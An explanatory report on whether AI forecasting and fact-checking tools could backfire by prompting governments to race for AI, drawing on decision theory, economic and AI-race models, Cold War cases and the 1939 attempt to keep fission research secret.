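# Could clearer public understanding of AI do harm? The replies to the backfire argument

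## What is the worry about helping society see AI more clearly?

Societal epistemics means how well a society's people and institutions find out what is true and what is likely to happen. Newspapers, courts, universities, statistical offices and intelligence agencies contribute to it, and increasingly so do AI systems. In the past few years, a fairly small group of researchers has argued that AI could improve societal epistemics a great deal, and that people should build tools to do this now, before governments and companies make their largest decisions about AI. The worry is that a government that understands AI better may also understand how much power AI could give it, and hurry to get that power before anyone else does. If so, even honest and competent work on public understanding could make the world more dangerous.

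### The tools, and the case for building them

Epistemic tools are AI systems built to improve how people reason. Qureshi (2025) gives fact checkers and forecasting systems as the main examples in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in more detail how such tools would work. In its forecasting sketch, a user types a question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions whose answers can be checked later, looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for other relevant information, and returns probabilities with an explanation. Forethought thinks a basic version is already within reach and rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters.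 With a scenario-planning tool, the user would describe a situation and a possible action. Language models would play the people and governments involved, with another model as referee. The system would run the game hundreds of times and report which moments most often changed the outcome. These results are harder to trust, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until that year arrives.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human fact-checking organisations have limited influence on what people believe, and that few people use or trust them. The hope is that AI systems could add missing context to claims much faster.

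Qureshi argues for helping society see AI more clearly by pointing to past failures. Institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, handled the early warnings about COVID-19 badly, and went into wars that every party later regretted. Advanced AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving only months for decisions that once took years. Forethought adds, in an essay on how AI could improve or damage epistemics, that the effects may compound, because people with good information and tools find it easier to recognise better ones than people without them do.

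Lukas Finnveden makes a bolder claim in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on Forethought's site. He thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Takeover here is a form of loss of control, an outcome in which advanced AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them. His reasoning is short. Hardly anyone with power wants AI to take over, so if it happens, it will mostly be because powerful people underestimated the chance of it. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover risk, his own probability of takeover would more than halve. (Beliefs are well calibrated when, of all the things a person calls 20 percent likely, about a fifth come true.)

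This is one researcher's judgement, which he presents as a subjective probability, not the output of a model. It assumes that people already have good beliefs, and he doesn't say how far any particular tool would move them. He means beliefs about the danger, but a forecasting tool that improved those would presumably also improve a defence ministry's beliefs about what AI could do for its army.

### The backfire argument

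That last possibility creates sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action's net effect is good or bad. *What I want from long-termists*, a blog post (Ball, 2022), gives an example from AI, where a successful effort to slow development in the United States might simply mean that an unrestrained Chinese system comes first. People can go ahead without knowing how large a benefit will be, but if they don't know whether the effect will be good or bad, they don't know whether to go ahead at all.

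The premises below set out the worry as it applies to epistemic tools. The division into premises is a reconstruction, since the people who have voiced the worry mostly did so in a paragraph or two.

1. Better reasoning makes companies and governments see the strategic value of AI sooner or more fully than they otherwise would. Strategic value is the military, economic and political power that advanced AI could give whoever controls it.
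2. They respond by racing, that is, by giving up safety for speed because they fear that someone will beat them.
3. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe.
4. The harm from this exceeds the good that better reasoning does in other ways.

Premise 1 describes the tools fairly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists high-quality forecasts of new technologies "and their strategic implications" among the tools' benefits. *Design sketches* adds that the main users, at least early on, will probably be governments, companies and other organisations rather than the general public. These are the same actors the critic fears will race.

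Premise 3 looks like the safest of the four, but specialists disagree about where the danger lies. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by experts on technology and international relations, examines whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can). If ambiguity is the larger problem, better reasoning would help address it, and the backfire argument would be much weaker. Extra entrants in a race might also split the available talent and chips and slow the leaders, though it would be rash to count on that.

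Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows only that better tools have a downside, not that they do harm overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a race is 50 percent, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent with a race and 10 percent without one. The overall risk is then 20 percent. If better tools raise the chance of a race to 70 percent and change nothing else, the overall risk rises to 24 percent. But the same tools ought to help people make fewer mistakes whether or not they are racing. If they cut the danger in both cases by a quarter, the overall risk falls to 18 percent, and the tools have done good despite the extra racing. If they cut it by only a tenth, the overall risk is 21.6 percent, and they have done harm. With these numbers, the tools must cut the danger by more than one sixth to do good overall.

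So someone can accept the first three premises and still want to build the tools. Finnveden implies that their net effect would be good, since his "more than halve" estimate covers takeover risk as a whole. The critic would answer that he considers what happens when people see the danger accurately, while real tools would also show them what they could gain. Forethought's *Design sketches* calls the tools "double-edged swords" and treats the view that they are good on balance as a judgement call that people should revisit.

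### Who has voiced the worry

The written versions of this worry mostly concern publicity about AI risk. The fullest is *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It describes trying to get a friend to care about the risk by explaining that AI could be enormously powerful within our lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing in the power, so the explanation starts there. But the power is also easier to understand, and the friend absorbs only that part, concludes that the right people had better build AI first, and goes to help them.

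Karnofsky says the friend adopted a "competition" frame, concerned with who builds powerful AI, over a "caution" frame, concerned with whether everybody loses together. He says he has seen something like this in several significant cases but feels he shouldn't give specifics, so nobody can check them. He worries most about people in and around government, especially in national security circles, because he sees a culture there that is preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that all countries share.

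He does not conclude that people should keep quiet, and he rejects the view that raising awareness has so far done more harm than good. He thinks that without those efforts there might have been more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would be working on the risks. He objects to spreading certain messages on their own. One is that powerful AI is important and perhaps imminent. Another is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful" and people who understand the danger poorly may stop worrying at the first reassuring news. He would much rather spread the idea that AI could harm the people who build it, which gives them a reason to slow down. He applied some of this to his own earlier series on AI, accepting podcast invitations but not seeking them out, in the hope of attracting people who would take in the details.

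*How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same thought to campaigns for a halt to AI development. After the first warnings about advanced AI, many listeners decided that nobody should build it, but a few decided that they should be the ones to build it. The post's author expects governments to split in the same way, and thinks the result could be worse because governments have much more power to do harm. The author favours a pause, but puts the chance that campaigning for one does net good at about 50%.

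The author also thinks the early warnings were no worse than silence, because they produced a field of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). A commenter disagreed, claiming that the warnings contributed directly to the founding and first funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If true, that would be a real case in which premises 1 and 2 held. But the claim is a one-line assertion in a comment thread, and it concerns a handful of founders and investors, who may behave differently from states.

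In another post, *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots*, the author describes being slightly against talking to governments about AGI before ChatGPT, for fear that they would invest in it and bring it closer. After ChatGPT set off a race anyway, the author came to see talking to governments as one of the best options left. The author's worry hadn't changed, but they no longer thought there was much left to keep secret.

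Publicity can also damage experts' credibility. If they warn of extinction and nothing terrible happens for fifteen years, people may stop listening at about the time the risk becomes acute. This problem has little to do with racing, and the backfire argument doesn't depend on it.

### From publicity to better reasoning

The claim that better reasoning may backfire goes well beyond the claim that publicity may backfire, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. A campaigner with two minutes of a minister's time has to leave things out, and in Karnofsky's story the damage comes from the missing half of the argument. Better reasoning tries to convey both the prize and the danger, so a tool that supplies the missing half seems like a remedy. Karnofsky's own advice, to aim for an audience that really understands the key points, also supports this view. His essay is therefore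 weaker evidence against epistemic tools than it may appear.

To carry the worry over, a critic needs some further reason to expect trouble. One possible reason is that the person asking, rather than the speaker, now selects what gets covered. A ministry that only asks which country will lead in two years will get accurate answers about who is ahead. A good tool might suggest related questions, as the one in *Design sketches* would, but the ministry can ignore them.

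The tools may also be better at showing AI's power than its danger. Finnveden observes that it is easier to measure whether somebody has built a powerful technology than whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. He expects forecasting systems to learn quickly to predict the next week, for which there is plenty of data, and to rely on human feedback for anything more than a year away. The strategic value of AI shows up early, in test scores and revenue, while the evidence on loss of control is thinner and more open to dispute. For some years, then, an honest forecasting system might give confident forecasts of AI's strategic value and vague ones of its danger, leaving its users with roughly the same impression as Karnofsky's friend. This is speculative, but it seems to me a more serious problem than the first, because it can arise without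 anyone misusing the tool or asking it a stupid question.

Both of these worries should shrink as the tools improve. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* raises one that might not. Suppose it became clear which of two rival powers would win an AI race. The side that expected to lose might see defeat as a threat to its existence and turn to extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones, while it still could. On this view, uncertainty helps prevent such measures, and a correct forecast removes it. The example doesn't quite fit premise 2, since the loser lashes out instead of speeding up, but it is still an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

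Advocates of epistemic tools have mostly prepared for other objections. Qureshi responds to the objections that companies will build the tools anyway, that work on them might speed up dangerous AI, and that people might misuse them, but not to the objection that an accurate forecast could start a race. The usual safeguard against misuse, which Forethought and Qureshi both support, is to distribute the tools widely so that no single group can use them to dominate the rest. This makes sense if the danger is that one group will exploit its better foresight. But if the danger is that too many governments will notice what AI could do for them, wide distribution could make the problem worse, although it would also inform the voters and legislators who might restrain those governments.

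### Which premise each reply attacks

Three replies to the backfire argument come up repeatedly. Different people have made them, often in response to worries about publicity, and combining them into a defence of better reasoning is again this report's reconstruction.

One reply is that the value of AI will become obvious whatever anyone does. This challenges premise 1 by questioning the tools' counterfactual effect, the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them. If governments were going to grasp the value of AI regardless, the tools wouldn't be the cause. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes points that support this reply, though it doesn't apply them to the backfire argument. It says that governments are obsessed with national security, that AGI matters greatly to it, and that governments can get more involved as AGI looks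 closer. The same post lists a more hostile race among the possible downsides of government control, so it doesn't help answer premise 2.

Another reply is that the actors who matter already know. This also disputes premise 1, but it is a claim about the present rather than a forecast, so different evidence bears on it. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI made this reply in the comments on *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*. He would probably go back in time to keep the idea of AI's power out of the mainstream, but he thinks it is too late now that ChatGPT is everywhere and billions have been invested. The rejoinder in that thread was that awareness comes in degrees, and governments could still give AI less attention than they do. Premise 1 includes the words "or more fully" for this reason.

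The remaining reply is that better reasoning reveals the danger as well as the prize. This challenges premise 2, because an actor who sees both may decide not to race. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI advisers that reasoned well would warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can manage, and that decision-makers could coordinate around the warning. A commenter on the pause post suggested persuading politicians that superintelligent AI may offer far more power to do indiscriminate harm than to do good or deter an enemy. If only some actors are persuaded and others race anyway, a defender of this reply can still challenge premise 4 by arguing that the caution outweighs the extra racing. None of the three replies challenges premise 3.

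## When can true information leave everyone worse off?

A more general answer to the critic is that understanding the world better does good unless somebody can show otherwise. Qureshi's version, offered as a rule of thumb, is that helping people to understand the world and coordinate with each other is usually good for humanity, at least if people are usually well intentioned. If the rule is sound, a critic of epistemic tools has to find something unusual about AI, but otherwise the critic and the tool builder have the same burden of proof.

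Qureshi defends the assumption about intentions by arguing that companies that pollute rivers and governments that start needless wars seldom set out to do harm. They get the facts wrong, fail to foresee the consequences, or miss a deal that would have been better for everyone. Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that when leaders fight instead of settling, it is often because they have trouble sharing information or making promises the other side can rely on. Forecasting and fact-checking help much more with information than with promises. A race looks a lot like a problem of promises, because both sides might prefer that everyone slow down, but neither can count on the other to do it.

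In a partial concession, a note to the same article quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He accepts that a world where everyone coordinates is far better than one where nobody does, but denies that every step towards more coordination must therefore help. Two firms that learn to coordinate only with each other, for example, have formed a cartel. Knowledge might work the same way, so that a small increase sometimes does harm even though a large one does good.

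Economists have known since at least 1971 that true information can hurt people even when nobody means any harm. This casts doubt on the rule of thumb.

### One person deciding alone

The best formal support for the rule is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The theorem concerns a person who must choose between several acts and can first make an observation that takes no money, time or effort. If she always picks the act with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are), observing before she chooses never lowers her expected utility, and raises it whenever the result might change her choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces forerunners of it to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

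Hosiasson's own example was a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where she can take pictures only if the weather is fine. The numbers here are invented. The trip is worth 100 to her if the weather is fine and −60 if it isn't, and the chance of fine weather is one half. Going is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average, and staying at home is worth nothing, so she goes.

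Now suppose she gets a free forecast that is right four times out of five. After a forecast of sun, going is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After a forecast of rain, it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so she stays at home. Each forecast comes up half the time, so she can expect 34 overall. If the forecast were right only 55 percent of the time, she would go either way and expect 20 again, and no forecast can take her below that.

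The general proof rests on the same fact. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, so her expected utility is the sum over k of the largest f(j, k). Someone who doesn't look must choose one act for all the results, so her expected utility is the largest sum of f(j, k) over k that any single act gives. The sum of the maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because someone who looks can always ignore the forecast and choose the same act for every result.

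Philosophers disagree about how widely Good's theorem holds, even for one person. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 somewhere between 10 and 60 percent, and can't justify a narrower range, has imprecise beliefs, as probably do many people who think about AI. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion clearly false.

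A race, though, breaks one condition of Good's theorem, which is that making the observation must not affect anything on which the success of the acts depends. Reading a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. But if two governments both read a forecast about their rivalry, each will react to it, and each one's best move depends on what the other does. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it considers only one decision-maker.

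### Two farmers and one harvest

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that public information can leave everyone in a group worse off. His example uses claims to corn that pay out in different states of the world, but a simpler case makes the same point.

Two farmers each have a harvest worth 100. Both know that a storm will destroy one of the harvests, but not which one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of their wealth, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They agree to split whatever survives. Each is then certain of 50, which has a utility of about 7.07.

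Suppose instead that a perfect forecaster announces whose field the storm will hit before the farmers have agreed on anything. The lucky farmer now has no selfish reason to share his 100, so he ends up with a utility of 10 and the other farmer with 0. Before the announcement, each could therefore expect a utility of only 5, even though the surviving harvest is still worth 100 and nobody has lied or made a mistake. A certain 25 also has a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up to half of the promised 50 to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that a whole community of cautious people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to say nothing until they had finished trading. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) reports that the conventional view in economics is still that better information about individual incomes damages insurance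 in this way.

The announcement does harm mainly because it comes before the farmers have signed and because nobody can do anything with the news except back out of the deal. If it came after they had signed, it would do no harm. Suppose instead that the unlucky farmer can use the warning to save half the crop. The announcement then leaves one farmer with 100 and the other with 50, an expected utility of 8.54, which is better than the 7.07 they had from sharing in ignorance. With these numbers, the warning leaves the farmers better off once it saves a little over 17 of the 100. They do better still, at 8.66 each, if they sign first and hear the warning afterwards.

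Hirshleifer accepted that public information had real social value wherever people could change what they produced in response. He thought this gain had to be weighed against the added risk to each person's share. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model and finds conditions under which public information is undesirable even when it is free and precise.

The argument applies fairly directly to AI, though Hirshleifer didn't make that connection. Two governments that each think they have an even chance of leading might agree to share the benefits, or to hold back together, because either could lose. A forecast that shows who will lead removes the leader's reason to sign. News of a danger that would affect both equally would not undermine such an agreement. Governments can also do something useful with a warning, unlike the farmers in the first version of the story.

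Hirshleifer's paper also shows why someone's eagerness to buy a forecast is poor evidence that the forecast benefits society. In his numerical example, each person starts with an expected utility of 9.54. If one person alone learns in advance which state of the world will occur and rearranges his holdings, his expected utility rises to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he also speculates on the news. If everyone learns it at the same time, everyone stays at 9.54. The lone insider's gain comes entirely from other people's losses. A defence ministry might pay a great deal to know more than its rival about where AI is going, and the world as a whole might not benefit.

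### When rivals learn where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

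To a team, winning with an AI that works is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. In each case they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

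When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two teams are at full enmity (1) and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose safety of 0.5, the laggard could win by dropping its own to just under 0.2. That would give the laggard nearly a one in five chance of success, whereas losing gives it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, so that the laggard could overtake only by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 percent, even though the stronger team wins.

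When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams cut corners on safety, because the strong ones expect to win anyway. With two teams at full enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability, again up to a maximum of 1. A team that doesn't know even its own capability can only weigh the slightly better chance of winning that comes from cutting safety against the slightly greater chance of disaster if it wins. If µ is large enough that capability counts for much more than haste, such a team takes no risks.

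The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams, with illustrative values for enmity and µ:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Making capabilities public is worse than keeping them private when µ is high, but better when enmity and µ are both low. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a race with private capabilities turns dangerous only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, while a race with public capabilities can turn dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. As µ grows, the chance that two teams are both weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls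 only as 1/µ.

They call this a special case of an information hazard. Two years earlier, Bostrom had published a typology of harms that knowledge can cause. The harm here requires neither a malicious reader nor a false belief. Both teams would rather win safely than cause a disaster, and both understand their situation perfectly.

It is easy to read too much into the ignorance column, which assumes that teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors defended this odd-sounding assumption by saying that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That was reasonable in 2013, but it is harder to believe of companies that now test each new system against their last one and their competitors' systems.

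The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. Its model has two states, and each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. The chance that state 1 wins is now exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)], where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its performance. If one state leads by 0.2 in performance, its chance of winning is 55 percent at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

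This changes whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are revealed, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. In a race that a small lead decides, the second effect is larger. As luck comes to matter more, a state gains less by cutting safety, and two states that know they are evenly matched raise their safety quickly. States that don't know each other's capabilities respond more slowly, because the typical gap between them is wide enough that a bit more luck hardly alters their chances at first.

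So public knowledge becomes better than private knowledge as a race becomes less decisive, but knowledge isn't necessarily better than ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that a race in which states don't even know their own capability is never riskier than one in which each knows its own. This result is more awkward for an epistemic tool, since one of its first uses would be to tell a government how good its own AI programme is.

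### Missiles, satellites and a secret programme

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States built its own in a hurry. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had over 1,000. An accurate public count might have prevented much of this buildup, so the case supports better information.

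The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is an example of the opposite. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and had not made speed a priority. He made it one after the launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race, because they didn't know how far behind they were.

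Sputnik is the closest of these cases to what the critic of epistemic tools fears, because true news reached the public and a race followed, but the resemblance is limited. The news came from a rival's rocket rather than an analyst's warning, and it drew attention to a lead in a contest that both governments had already entered. The cases together can't confirm the model either. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose them to show how it works, with roughly one case for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or private information. A historian could find other reasons for each decision. For example, South Africa's rivals may not have wanted to race it anyway.

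Both models leave out serious errors like the US Air Force's belief in a missile gap. Their teams may lack information, but they never hold a mistaken view of the odds. Good fact-checkers and forecasters spend much of their time correcting such errors, and none of the models' three conditions allows for this. Correction doesn't always calm people down, however. The Americans overestimated Soviet missiles but underestimated Soviet satellites, and learning the truth about the satellites started the rush.

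### What the models imply about the value of AI

The information in these models is about who is ahead in capability and by how much. The backfire argument is mostly about the strategic value of AI, which the models treat as part of enmity. Emery-Xu and his co-authors give two reasons why enmity might be high: the states may be old rivals, or the technology may give the winner such an advantage that losing would badly harm the other side's security. A government that comes to appreciate the strategic value of AI therefore moves from a low e towards a high one. In the table above, with µ at 2 and capabilities public, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 23 to 42 percent.

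This is better evidence for the critic than the headline result about public and private knowledge, because enmity raises the danger under all the information conditions. It also shows why Qureshi's rule of thumb needs a stronger assumption than good intentions. The teams at e = 1 mind losing very much, as most governments would, but they aren't malicious.

Governments might also learn how decisive a race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast how long a bomb would take, and they poured in money and put less weight on safety relative to speed. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that the race had come to look more decisive to the Americans because they could see what extra effort would achieve. A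 good forecasting tool that revealed a clear path to AGI might have the same effect. If the tool showed that the path was mostly hype, it would reduce the pressure to race, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that unfounded excitement about rapid and certain progress adds needless risk.

Neither model shows whether better information would start a race, because both begin with the competitors already racing. They can't represent a government that stays out because it hasn't noticed AI, or one that drops out because it has thought harder. Both also assume that everyone knows exactly how safety affects the chance of disaster, so no one in them can learn how dangerous the technology is. They also leave out treaties. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that information can help where agreements are possible, because each state can make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing.

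### Confidence about who will win

In the Emery-Xu model, a state that finds out it is hopelessly behind calms down. Eric Drexler's *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns of the opposite, and gives the example of a losing state that sets off a nuclear explosion high above the leading country's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the leading country would retaliate in kind.

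The two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about what the laggard can do. Emery-Xu and his co-authors study accidents, and say that they set aside the risk that a rival attacks to stop a shift in power. In their model, a laggard can only cut corners or accept defeat, so news that it has no hope of winning makes it careful. If it could also attack, the same news could lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk of war, and no one has a model that measures both risks on the same scale.

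Drexler's essay makes a weaker case against epistemic tools than it might seem, because he expects the uncertainty to last. Algorithms keep improving in ways that upset predictions based on computing power, and neither side can be sure what the other has stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. If he is right that no amount of intelligence or investment can remove such doubts, a forecasting tool won't either, and the dangerous moment of clarity may never come.

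He also grants that a country may wrongly believe it is losing. Better information would help then, as it would have helped with the missile gap. He recommends partial disclosure rather than ignorance. Rivals would be able to verify particular facts about each other's weapons while other details stayed hidden, so that they would know enough to trust an agreement but couldn't be sure of winning a fight.

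### How much of the presumption survives

There is still a weak presumption that information helps. A proof supports it for someone who decides alone, but the critic is worried about rivals who watch each other, and no general result shows that information helps or harms them. The effect depends on how much they mind losing and how far a small lead decides the race, and nobody has measured either for AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors admit that it is difficult to quantify how decisive a lead was even in races that ended decades ago.

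The balance tips slightly towards information because the safest condition in the models, in which nobody knows anything, is not available. Governments already have opinions about AI and about one another, and some are wrong. Withholding good tools would leave the wrong opinions in place, and there is no reason to think these are mostly reassuring. People can also act on what they learn, which in the farmers' case was enough to turn a harmful announcement into a useful one.

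The presumption is weakest for a tool that tells bitter rivals exactly how close they are, or which of them will win, when a small lead would be decisive. It is much stronger for a tool that helps them check whether the other side is keeping a promise. A single forecasting system could do both, so its builders can't just assume that better understanding helps. They have to ask what its users will want to know and, as with the farmers, whether they will learn it before or after they make a deal.

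## Will the strategic value of AI become obvious whatever anyone does?

The dangers of learning about a race are a much weaker objection to epistemic tools if governments would learn the same things without them. The full reply depends on four claims, and this list is again a reconstruction.

- The value of AI shows itself in products, profits and public demonstrations.
- Governments and rival companies watch these closely.
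- They will therefore recognise the strategic value of AI before long, and better reasoning can bring that moment forward only slightly.
- Bringing it forward slightly does little harm.

People tend to leave out the last claim, and it is the one that gives the reply most trouble.

### Herd's argument, and his doubts about it

Seth Herd argues for most of this in his March 2025 post on whether governments will control AGI. He expects plenty of evidence to appear before AGI does, because AI systems are improving fairly steadily and people pay attention to anything that might kill them or make them rich. Elected politicians may be slow to understand it, but national security analysts, whose job is to think about the balance of power, will probably notice earlier and tell them. As precedent, Herd cites states' moves to control nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography once they saw how much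 these mattered. Those states slowed the spread of missiles only moderately and failed to control cryptography.

He admits he is not an expert on government and that he wrote in a hurry to meet a deadline for public comments on American AI policy. He gives no evidence of how quickly security agencies have noticed earlier technologies, so the idea that analysts will see AI's strategic value first is little more than a reasonable guess.

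Herd doesn't know whether it would be good for governments to notice AI's strategic value earlier. Government control could mean fewer AGI projects, and so fewer chances for someone to release a dangerous system or use one maliciously. Governments are also usually more patient than companies. The drawbacks are the more hostile race and the chance that its winner would keep its power permanently. Herd therefore asks whether people who understand AGI should publicise the reasons for governments to control it. He considers doing so one of the few "levers" they have.

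That question would be pointless if publicity couldn't change when governments act. Herd thinks governments will come to recognize AI's strategic value, but also thinks outsiders might speed this up, so his view only partly supports the reply.

### What anyone can see in 2026

The claim that AI's value is on public display has become much easier to defend since Herd wrote. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cites unnamed sources for its figure, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Press reports six weeks earlier had put the figure at a little over $40 billion, and the size of the jump is a reason for caution. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relies on one unnamed person for its figure for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Both figures are unaudited.

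Capital spending is easier to check, because the largest spenders are listed companies that publish accounts. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares the four companies' planned spending with the $410 billion they spent the year before. Auditors can't confirm the 2026 figure yet because it is only a plan, and both figures include warehouses and ordinary computing as well as AI.

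The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about half a percent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent on the test's standard set-up. A defence ministry would probably care more about *Path to Astra* (September 2026), in which OpenAI announced that the same model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

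Anyone can find this evidence without a forecasting tool, and developers that need investors' money have good reason to publicize it. But most of it is evidence that AI is useful and sells well. A government could watch these numbers climb and conclude that AI is a very good software industry. The belief most likely to set off a desperate race is that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else permanently, and sales figures are weak evidence for that. Herd himself observed in 2025 that governments had so far responded to AI as a useful military technology, not to the full potential of AGI.

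### The attempt to keep fission quiet

People worried about AI have looked to nuclear fission as a precedent for some time. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, introduced Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons years ahead and tried to reduce the danger. His case is a fair test of the reply because he tried to keep hostile governments from noticing a technology whose value might have seemed bound to become obvious anyway.

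By January 1939 physicists knew that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction could follow, and possibly a bomb. In February Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 *Physics Today* article by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews.

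In March both the New York and the Paris groups found that fission releases neutrons. The French published, but in New York Szilard persuaded his colleagues to hold back their papers for the moment. His friends proposed a wider scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised support.

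Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the edge of the New York group. He might lose credit and funding if others published first. He had also learned of an American news release wrongly announcing that a Washington laboratory had already found the crucial neutrons. On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about two and a half.) Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes began in both countries. Weart thinks the same may have happened in the Soviet Union.

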